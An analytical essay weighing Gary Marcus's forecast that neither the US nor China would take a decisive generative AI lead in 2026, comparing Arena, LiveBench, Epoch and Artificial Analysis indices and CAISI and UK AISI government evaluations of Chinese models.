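# Gary Marcus's forecast that no country would take a decisive AI lead in 2026

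## What Marcus predicted and how it could be judged

In December 2025, Gary Marcus predicted in his newsletter, Marcus on AI, that no country would take a decisive lead in generative AI during 2026. Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a long-standing critic of how companies build artificial intelligence. He also founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code. Most of the debate about them concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text from very large amounts of it and can then answer questions and write programs.

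In practice, "no country" means neither the United States nor China. The main American developers are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Their main Chinese rivals are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). All seven compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The Chinese companies have released many of their best models as open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. The three American companies keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. They often express the gap between the two countries as a lag, the number of months it takes a Chinese model to match a level of capability that an American model has reached.

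### The forecast

The prediction was the third item in Marcus's post *Six (or seven) predictions for AI 2026*. The post was out by 22 December 2025, when a legal-technology blog ran an item called *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025). The first two predictions were that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that household robots would remain "all demo and very little product". The fourth to sixth were more work on alternatives to LLMs, a loss of faith on Wall Street and a political backlash. In the seventh, Marcus said he expected the other six to do worse than his predictions from the year before, because the field had become less stagnant and more open to new ideas.

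Marcus attached no measure, threshold or probability to his forecast about countries, and he did not define "decisive". One reader asked in the comments under the post whether he meant benchmark performance, economic and strategic benefits, or something else. Marcus had been much more exact a year earlier, in a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, set a deadline at the end of 2027 and appointed a panel of judges. Brundage agreed to pay $20,000 to charity if AI systems could do fewer than eight of the tasks, and Marcus agreed to pay $2,000 if they could do at least eight.

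Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, but that score is less useful here than it looks because it leaves out the one prediction that bears on the race between the countries. He gave that prediction, the forerunner of this one, only medium confidence. Marcus predicted that technical moats (advantages in method that competitors cannot readily copy) would stay elusive and that American and Chinese models would become broadly similar, with some European systems catching up too.

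That earlier prediction, that models would converge, was also bolder than the one he made for 2026. It implied something close to parity, with the best American and Chinese models about equally capable. The 2026 forecast allows for a clear leader, as long as the lead is not too large or too lasting. The two claims are easy to confuse, and Marcus has at times put them side by side.

### Why he expected no decisive lead

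The reasoning goes back to January 2025. DeepSeek had just released a model close to the state of the art which, by Marcus's account, cost about a fiftieth as much to train as its predecessors. It followed this within weeks with r1, a rival to OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, brought out something cheaper still, and a Hong Kong lab made a weaker version of r1 with even less training data. Marcus responded with *China just redefined the global AI race* (2025), an essay that ran in Fortune and that The Spectator carried as *Has China pulled ahead in the race for AI supremacy?*

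Marcus's argument starts from the claim that LLMs are easy to replicate. The methods are public or nearly so, and a competitor can often build on someone else's work. DeepSeek, Marcus noted, reportedly got its start by retraining Llama, which Meta had released openly. If the methods are easy to copy, nobody has a technical moat, so more competitors arrive and each can match a new model soon after it appears. Competitors then undercut each other, which lowers prices and keeps profits thin, and new technical leads last "months or even weeks, not years". Marcus concluded that unless something changed, there might be years in which neither country took a decisive lead, whatever the United States spent on data centers.

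In the same essay, Marcus also made the stronger claim that the two countries were "quickly converging on a tie". He thought, however, that the United States could still regain a clear lead if a company, agency or university found an approach other than LLMs. If such a breakthrough had come in 2026, people could have disputed whether it counted as a lead in generative AI.

The absence of a moat supports the forecast less securely than it seems to, partly because the argument is about companies and the forecast is about countries. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google copy each other's methods within weeks, so that none of them can stay ahead, a company in Beijing or Hangzhou might not be able to do the same, because the three American companies also share other advantages, above all access to the best chips. Brundage had pressed this point in an interview that Marcus quoted at length, saying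 that DeepSeek may have found clever ways to get more out of its chips but would still have benefited from having many more of them, as OpenAI did when it moved quickly from o1 to its successor o3. Marcus agreed that chip supply would still matter, but said that Brundage gave too much weight to hardware and too little to advances in software.

The other difficulty is that short leads can add up to a permanent one. If a baker introduces a new pastry every month and a neighbor copies each one six months later, no pastry stays exclusive for more than half a year, yet on any given day the first shop sells six that the second does not. In the same way, if American labs keep releasing models and Chinese labs keep matching them later, each lead is fleeting, as Marcus said, but the United States is ahead the whole time. His argument gives a reason to think that the follower can always copy the leader's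 latest advance, but not that it will close the gap.

Marcus returned to the subject twice in 2026. In *China catches up*, published in June, he declared that the outcome he had been warning about since the summer of 2023 had arrived. The essay focuses mostly on the financial side of his argument. He argued that LLMs are expensive to build and run, too unreliable to command premium prices for long, and "easily replicated", which leads to price wars and may wreck the American industry. About two weeks later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model. On 21 July (the date comes from the Japanese site TechFeed), Marcus published a longer piece, *China has all but caught up*. He called Kimi K3 "largely on a par with the best American models" and cited Z.ai's GLM 5.2 and a new Qwen model as signs that it was not an isolated success.

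Marcus also wrote that his January 2025 essay had warned that the United States would not win decisively if it kept concentrating on LLMs, and that the two countries would converge on a tie. "That's basically what has happened," he wrote. His summary of the essay is fair. But in December he forecast less than a tie for 2026, and that forecast could still be correct even if Kimi K3 fell well short of the best American models. His July title also describes slightly less than a tie, since having "all but" caught up means still being behind.

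### Four readings of "decisive lead"

Marcus did not define a decisive lead, so anyone judging the forecast has to supply a definition. Four definitions are reasonable, and the forecast would be wrong under different conditions for each.

- *First place.* A country leads decisively if it has the best model throughout the year. The forecast fails if one country holds the top position from January to December.
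- *Lag.* A country leads decisively if the other is more than some stated number of months behind. The forecast fails if the lag grows past that number.
- *Lock-in.* A country leads decisively if the other can no longer catch up. The forecast fails if the follower loses the means of closing the gap.
- *Advantage.* A country leads decisively if its better models bring it a lasting economic or military advantage. The forecast fails if such an advantage appears and persists.

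First place is the easiest test to check and the hardest on Marcus. If first place never changed hands, even a margin too small for any user to notice would count as a decisive lead, and the answer may depend on which ranking one consults. But other forecasters have used a similar test. The State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, and gave two examples of leaderboards that would qualify. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* later described the open question as whether a Chinese model can reach number one and hold the position long enough to change how the market sees the race. The report's prediction is compatible with Marcus's, because a Chinese model that took first place for a fortnight would have made both come true on this reading.

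If a lead is measured by how far other countries lag behind, the judgment depends on how many months count as decisive. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, put the American lead at seven months and gave export controls part of the credit. If six months is decisive, then by that estimate the United States already had a decisive lead around the start of 2026. Marcus was then either wrong from the start or right only in the narrow sense that a country can't take a lead it already has. If the threshold is a year, the American lead was five months short of it. His own writing suggests a threshold of about a year. He contrasted leads of weeks or months with leads of years, and his example of a company on top of the world was OpenAI in early 2023, when, as he remembered it, nobody else had a model close to GPT-4. Twelve months is still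 a choice, though, and a threshold of nine would also be consistent with what he wrote.

Lock-in fits Marcus's argument best, because a moat is what stops others from catching up. He was also least likely to be wrong on this reading, since twelve months is a short time to show that a country with several competent labs can never close a gap. If the lag widened from seven months to fourteen, Marcus could reply that China would close it in 2027. Evidence against him would be indirect, such as a trailing country whose lag grows with each release and which has too little computing capacity to reverse the trend.

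The case for the advantage reading is that it captures why governments care. The Council on Foreign Relations described the two countries as racing for the "economic and military advantages" of advanced AI, and the reader who questioned Marcus under his post raised the same possibility. Marcus has long doubted that being first brings much of either. He wrote in January 2025 that getting to GPT-5 first might give the winner better boilerplate but "not military genius". On this reading he could be right even if American models were far ahead all year, provided the lead brought no lasting advantage. But such advantages take years to appear, so the question is unlikely to be settled by the end of December 2026.

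These readings can give different verdicts on the same year. Suppose that American labs stay in front all year and that Chinese labs match each advance seven months later. The forecast is then false on first place. On lag, it is true if the threshold is a year and false if it is six months. It is true on lock-in, because the Chinese labs keep catching up, and false on parity. Nobody can tell yet whether it is true on advantage. Judging whether Marcus was right therefore requires choosing a reading as well as comparing the models.

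### Scoring a forecast without a measure

People have disagreed before about how to score Marcus's predictions. He claimed seven out of seven for his predictions about 2024 and asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the inverse of each prediction and asked which version looked more correct in hindsight. Marcus had predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, so the inverse was fewer than seven or more than ten, and Habryka counted over twenty. Marcus had also predicted "no massive advance", but Habryka thought that models like o1 and o3 obviously qualified as one. Habryka gave Marcus 0.8 out of 1 for "very little moat for anyone", the prediction from which the 2026 forecast developed. He hesitated to give full marks because the leading companies had stayed the same for years, which one would not expect if moats were weak.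 His total was 3.25 out of seven, though he allowed that someone else might reach four or, at a stretch, five.

One reader was surprised to agree with Marcus on almost every point. This reader said that GPT-5 had not appeared in 2024, although people in late 2023 had talked as if it were a few months off, and that it was far from clear that companies trying out AI would keep using it. Marcus was less polite and called the exercise uncharitable. He had explicitly named GPT-5 as a yardstick, and it had not been released. People in the exchange disagreed about what would have counted as a massive advance, though hardly anyone disputed what had been released in 2024. The phrase "decisive lead" is open to the same dispute.

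The inverse of the 2026 forecast is that one country takes a decisive lead in generative AI. Inverting the forecast does not clarify what "decisive" means, but it does show how much room Marcus left himself. On all but the strictest reading, he would be right if China led narrowly, if the two countries were level, or if the United States led by half a year. The inverse requires one country to pull away from a rival that had been keeping within reach. Most informed people would probably have picked his version in December 2025, so he deserves only modest credit if it comes true. The inverse of the tie, by contrast, is that one country is clearly ahead, and anyone who accepted the estimate of a seven-month American lead would have thought that a better description of the world when the year began.

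A user of Manifold, a prediction market that runs on play money, turned Marcus's predictions for 2029 into nine questions, including whether the LLM race will be "basically a tie between China and U.S." Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* (the spelling is the creator's) put the probability of a tie at 20% in February 2026, and Manifold's March figures put it at 22%. The March figure came from a market with sixteen traders and about 600 units of play money staked across all nine questions, so one or two bets could account for the rise. It also predates Kimi K3 by four months.

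The market has a closing year of 2028, and its creator, like everyone else, has trouble with definitions. The creator plans to resolve the questions by some sort of "general consensus" and admits this is vague enough to be a reason not to bet. Another user had opened a separate market on the 2026 list with tighter criteria, but the creator of the 2029 market was not persuaded, objecting to forecasters who score themselves, to language models as judges and to polls of traders with a stake in the answer. The price is also for parity several years out, so a trader could give a tie in 2029 only one chance in five and still be nearly certain that no country would take a decisive lead in 2026.

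## Public leaderboards and composite indices

### Votes on Arena

On the website Arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous AI models and votes for the better one. Arena uses the votes to give each model an Elo rating, much as chess federations rate players. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated d points above another should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). Equal ratings mean an even split, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

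Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, compared American and Chinese models by their Arena scores. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. Stanford HAI reported the difference as 2.7% and wrote that the gap had "effectively closed".

Under the formula, a 39-point lead corresponds to about 56% of the votes for the American model. The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, which has no clear meaning because the zero on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predicted vote, and the same gap would then be 1.6%.

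A 56 to 44 split is close for someone choosing a chatbot, who would prefer the Chinese answer 44% of the time. Stanford HAI's description of the gap as "closed" is harder to defend, because the gap had grown over the previous year. In February 2025 DeepSeek's R1 was only 5 points behind OpenAI's o1 on the same ranking. The later 39-point gap was also larger than the 22 points separating the four leading American companies (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI).

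### Kimi K3 and the leaderboard prediction

In July a Chinese model reached first place on one of Arena's rankings, the front-end coding board, where people judge web pages built by the models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 entered it on 16 July with 1,679 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 1,631 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,618, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models*. The company's previous model had ranked 18th. By the Elo formula, K3 would win about 57% of votes against Fable 5, a slightly bigger lead than the American one in text in March.

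Fortune (2026) reported that Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, believed open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. That was true of web pages, but in Arena's broader text ranking K3 was in the top ten and not first. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 finished that ranking ahead of the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and level with GPT-5.6 Sol. The headline of the next day's article, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was therefore an overstatement.

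Google led the text ranking by October, though Benaich (2026) qualified this with "for now" in *State of AI Report 2026* and described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. How long K3 kept its place in front-end coding is less clear, because the report's scorecard mentions only that it reached that place in July.

That scorecard, State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, graded the report's leaderboard prediction a "Hit" based only on K3's front-end result. But before the grading, State of AI had written that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar", and that the result should cover broad capability and survive routine leaderboard updates. Building web pages is a subtask, and the scorecard itself describes K3's lead as "not overall or sustained model supremacy".

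State of AI Report advises readers to be suspicious of its partial grades because the people who make the predictions also grade them. Here the full hit looks more doubtful than a partial would. The report defines a "partial" as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, which describes this case well. The hit could still be defended on the original wording alone, "a major leaderboard". Either way, if Marcus's forecast is read as being about first place, K3 prevents an American sweep only if rankings for single tasks count.

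### Bloomberg's percentages

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, also reports the gap as a percentage. It uses scores from LiveBench, which marks models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks. A percentage makes more sense for LiveBench than for Arena, because a LiveBench score of zero means a model earned no marks.

According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the gap averaged 10% to 15% over the twelve months before it began to close, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The June figure predates Kimi K3. The analysts linked the change to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had topped the global ranking in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming job by itself.

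A report by the analyst Robert Lea, covered by Bloomberg on 5 October, put the US lead over China in AI at 3%. The figure has circulated mostly in Chinese media. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, summarizes the Bloomberg story, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeats the number. The scores behind it come from LiveBench, where DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, had 81.1 and the best Anthropic model had 83.4, a difference of 2.8%.

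V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on the same scores, and two other Chinese models were in the top fifteen. Lea called V4.1 Flash comparable to the leading American systems but warned that such rankings change. This ranking compares a September release from DeepSeek with American models that OpenAI and Anthropic had replaced by mid-November.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Arena and LiveBench each depend on one kind of test. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is difficult because no two models have been run on quite the same tests, and 60% on a hard test may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Epoch compares models much as examiners compare students who took different exams, which works as long as enough students have exams in common.

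Epoch AI gives each model one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which describes how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model's expected score on a benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch fits all these numbers together to best reproduce the models' actual scores. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. As with Elo, only the differences between models' numbers matter. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a capability number, and Epoch leaves out Elo-type rankings because its method requires scores between 0 and 1.

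Every model that led the index from 2023 through 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of fourteen. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. In spring 2026, the American government's testing center estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. American companies also set every new high in 2026 up to 1 September, first OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to Epoch's data.

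For 2026, Epoch AI published a different comparison, between open-weight and closed models. It found that from January to late May the best open-weight model was four months behind the best closed one on average, and 8 points behind on the index. In another analysis, Epoch AI calculated that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes nearly seven months, longer than the four-month lag.

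The discrepancy comes mostly from what counts as catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with an older record holder if it scored higher in at least 5% of those runs. This rule is generous, and when Epoch instead required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

The four-month lag is for open-weight models and the earlier seven-month lag is for Chinese models, so the two figures don't show that China nearly halved its lag. The two groups only partly overlap. In July 2024 the best open-weight model on the index was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, so Chinese models were further behind than open-weight ones, and Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. Epoch had previously estimated the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, roughly the same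 period in which it found the seven-month Chinese lag. The open-weight lag had therefore grown slightly, from three months to four, by the spring of 2026.

In Epoch's September data, the best American model at the start of 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro, was 8.6 points ahead of the best Chinese one, DeepSeek-V3.2. The gap widened to 10.7 points in late April, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max narrowed it to 8.2 in May, and Kimi K3 narrowed it to 5.2 in July. The scores are uncertain by a few points each way, and the 90% intervals for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 barely overlap.

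### Three ways to count the months

Turning such a gap into months requires another choice, because new models arrive at intervals and a Chinese model will usually score between two American ones. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, sets out three ways of dealing with this and applies them to Kimi K3, which came out in July with a score between those of GPT-5.3 Codex (February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (March).

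- *Next model above.* Counting from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, which K3 had not quite matched, gives 4.4 months. This flatters the follower.
- *Next model below.* Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex, which K3 had already passed, gives 5.3 months. This flatters the leader.
- *Fitted trend.* Drawing a line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines gives 6.1 months. The result depends on the choice of line, and a line will hide a sudden jump.

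scaling01 had to use a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3, and Epoch later settled on 157.3. K3 still falls between the same two American models, so the first two figures stand. Epoch's own trend line for record-setting models passed 157.3 in about the second week of February, which would make K3 five months late.

Epoch's count for the two countries uses a version of the first method, repeated daily, so the lag grows until the follower releases something better. On the day K3 came out, the lag was a little over four months. By 1 September no Chinese model had beaten K3, and the lag had reached six months, although the models themselves had not changed. Someone who considers a six-month lead decisive could have judged Marcus's forecast right and then wrong within seven weeks. With a threshold of one year, which fits his writing better, the forecast held on both dates.

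All three methods measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Another approach is to estimate how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. scaling01 estimated a score of 161 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and projected that Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, eleven months after the announcement. The range given for this forecast is about nine to fourteen months.

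### Artificial Analysis and the autumn standings

K3's estimated lag depended more on the choice of index than on the choice of method. On the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scaling01 estimated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when measured against the nearest American models and 2.9 months behind when measured by the fitted trend. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on that index but never catch up on Epoch's.

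The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks, with weights that Artificial Analysis chooses. scaling01 objected that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index and that it ignores how hard each benchmark is. On this view, the index measures everyday usefulness, where K3 is stronger, more than general ability. In Epoch's first tests, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. scaling01's criticism seems fair, although a buyer may care more about the everyday tasks.

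The table compares the best September score from each of four Chinese developers with the best American scores. The Intelligence Index figures come from an Artificial Analysis announcement that the newsletter The Code reposted. The Chinese models in that announcement are all open-weight.

| Developer | Epoch Capabilities Index, 1 September | Intelligence Index, September |
|---|---|---|
| Best American | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
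| Moonshot | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | 44 (Kimi K3) |
| Alibaba | 156.4 (Qwen 3.8 Max) | 40 (Qwen3.8 2.4T) |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 (V4 Pro 0813) | 36 (V4 Pro 0813) |
| Z.ai | 152.0 (GLM-5.2) | 44 (GLM-5.3) |

Epoch's column is effectively older because it has no scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 or GLM-5.3. Neither column includes DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the model behind Bloomberg's 3% figure. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the related Sol, had put the company in second place on its index.

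In July, Artificial Analysis had K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5. In September, on a revised version of the index, Fable 5 scored 50 and K3 scored 44. The gap had doubled because the tests were different. Among other changes, Artificial Analysis had added 657 business tasks that are not public. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell further behind Fable 5, from one point to three, so the revision did not hurt only Chinese models.

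### Tuning, ceilings and style

Private tasks matter because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, and test questions can also end up in the training data by accident. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder on public benchmarks. It warns that its index may therefore understate the gap between open-weight and closed models.

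A newer test shows a gap much larger than 3%. On the tax tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8% of attempts, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1.2%, GLM-5.3 0.4%, and Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max none. But these tasks cover only one profession, and Surge AI sells data to AI developers. The scoring is also so strict that an attempt meeting 90% of the requirements fails, just like one meeting none. GPT-6 Astra passed only 4.8%, and one of Google's smaller models did worse than DeepSeek's.

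The percentage gap between two models can also shrink just because both are getting close to full marks. Suppose one model always makes half as many mistakes as another. When they score 80 and 60, the weaker model is 25% behind. When they score 97.5 and 95, it is less than 3% behind, though it still makes twice as many mistakes. LiveBench scores are not yet that high, but the effect is already visible. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash fell 18.9 points short of full marks and the best Anthropic model 16.6, so DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points. Epoch's method corrects for some of this by giving little weight to benchmarks that no longer separate the best models. Arena has a ceiling too, because two models that both answer ordinary questions well will split the votes on those questions, however far apart they are on hard ones.

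Voters also tend to prefer long, neatly formatted answers. The Arena ratings that Stanford HAI used include a statistical correction for this, but it can't remove the whole effect. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies can try out several variants on Arena before choosing one, and that training on Arena-style data improves results on Arena-style tests. Unlike tuning and ceilings, these habits could favor either country. Style matters most in front-end coding, where appearance is part of what people judge. K3's first place there shows that voters liked its web pages best, but a good-looking page can still have poor code.

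## Government tests of Chinese models

Many of the benchmarks behind the public indices are open to everyone, including the developers whose models are ranked. Two government bodies also test Chinese models, using some tasks that developers cannot see.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the standards agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of their "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quoted this wording in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. CAISI's work is broader than that, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists other duties, including assessing the capabilities of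 American and "adversary" systems. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organization within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its published comparisons of open-weight and closed models are about hacking.

CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, provides a baseline for 2026. CAISI published the results in December, the month of Marcus's forecast, and called the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer. Kimi scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge exam, against 89.8% for GPT-5, and did slightly better than GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems. The gap was much wider on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that take many steps, where Kimi scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

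### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek's new flagship, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out tests, whose tasks are not public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language. The other was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. The table gives the percentages CAISI (2026) reported in May.

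| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
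| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All five | Overall score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI calculates the overall score using item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. The formula resembles Epoch's, but CAISI applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope, in effect assuming that all tasks separate models equally well. A model of ability θ then solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))), and CAISI estimates θ and δ from which models solved which tasks. It weights the five domains equally, so among these nine benchmarks ARC-AGI-2 counts for as much as the three mathematics tests together.

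CAISI then rescales the scores so that, as in Arena's ratings, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so its odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, or at odds of 1 to 1, GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1 and should succeed about 93% of the time. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

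CAISI converts gaps in points into months by plotting every model's score against its release date. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier, so it was about that far behind. The fitted trend lines for the two countries are also roughly eight months apart.

Progress was very fast during part of those eight months. GPT-5.5 scored 261 points higher than Opus 4.6, which is only about two months older, and that gap is more than half of GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro.

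### Public and held-out tasks

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's results on public tests were fairly consistent with this. V4 Pro was at most 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public tests of science, mathematics and software, and it beat Opus 4.6 on four of them. But on the two held-out tests, it was 33 and 34 points behind GPT-5.5.

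The two software tests give the clearest comparison, because they cover the same field and neither model is close to a perfect score on either. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on PortBench. This difference might suggest that DeepSeek had tuned its model to the public test.

But GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, shows almost the same pattern. It scored 73% on the public software test and 41% on PortBench, within three points of V4 Pro both times. OpenAI may have tuned its small model for the public test too, or PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, whatever their nationality. V4 Pro's largest deficit, 39 points, came on the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond. Those challenges are public, so secrecy can't explain the gap, although DeepSeek had less reason to prepare for them because it had left the benchmark out of its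 report. The held-out results are good evidence that V4 Pro was weaker than its public scores suggested, but much poorer evidence about why.

### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to win. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and NIST describes the center as a key element in efforts to advance American leadership. An anonymous commenter in an online thread, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, gave an uncharitable reading of the V4 Pro result, that American models do best on benchmarks "that only the US government can run". The commenter thought a Chinese-led evaluation might well reach the opposite conclusion.

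That complaint applies to PortBench and little else in the suite. A private foundation controls the ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and the other seven benchmarks are public, including the one with the widest gap. CAISI also committed to its suite before seeing the results, ran V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was working properly. Some findings favored DeepSeek. V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs.

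Even if the tests are chosen in advance, officials can still choose which reports to publish. Khanna cited press accounts that CAISI had been unable to publish some of its model assessments, and asked the Commerce Secretary to explain. One director had lost the job after four days in April, and the next resigned in July. None of this shows that anyone altered a result, but the published reports can mislead if officials withhold others.

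The result is also hard to reconcile with the public rankings that show a gap of a few percent. It agrees much better with Epoch's average lag of seven months for 2023 to 2025, which is based on different benchmarks and a different formula. The choice of tests seems to matter more than who runs them, since DeepSeek and CAISI got similar scores when they gave the model the same test.

CAISI's next full assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), put the lag at about six months. It rated GLM-5.2, from June 2026, as similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It is unclear how much China had gained, because the July results omit ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and include a second cybersecurity benchmark instead. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below V4 Pro, while Claude Mythos Preview reached 80%. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in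 coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

### Kimi K3 and the cyber tests

Kimi K3, the main evidence in Marcus's July essay, is the Chinese model that matters most for his forecast. CAISI and UK AISI tested it together in July, but only in cybersecurity. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which they updated in August, covers a limited set of tests because of how they had to host the model.

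One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven. The averages don't measure relative skill, because the steps differ in size and, as TechInformed noted, the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. K3's single success shows that it could do everything the task required, though it usually failed to do all of it in one run.

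The other test was ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can develop a known flaw into a working attack. K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI based its overall cyber estimate for K3 on this benchmark alone, which has 41 tasks, all about flaws in one component of the Chrome browser. The estimates for other models drew on more tasks and more kinds of hacking, so UK AISI and CAISI gave K3 a wider margin of error. They also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the comparison covers what the models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

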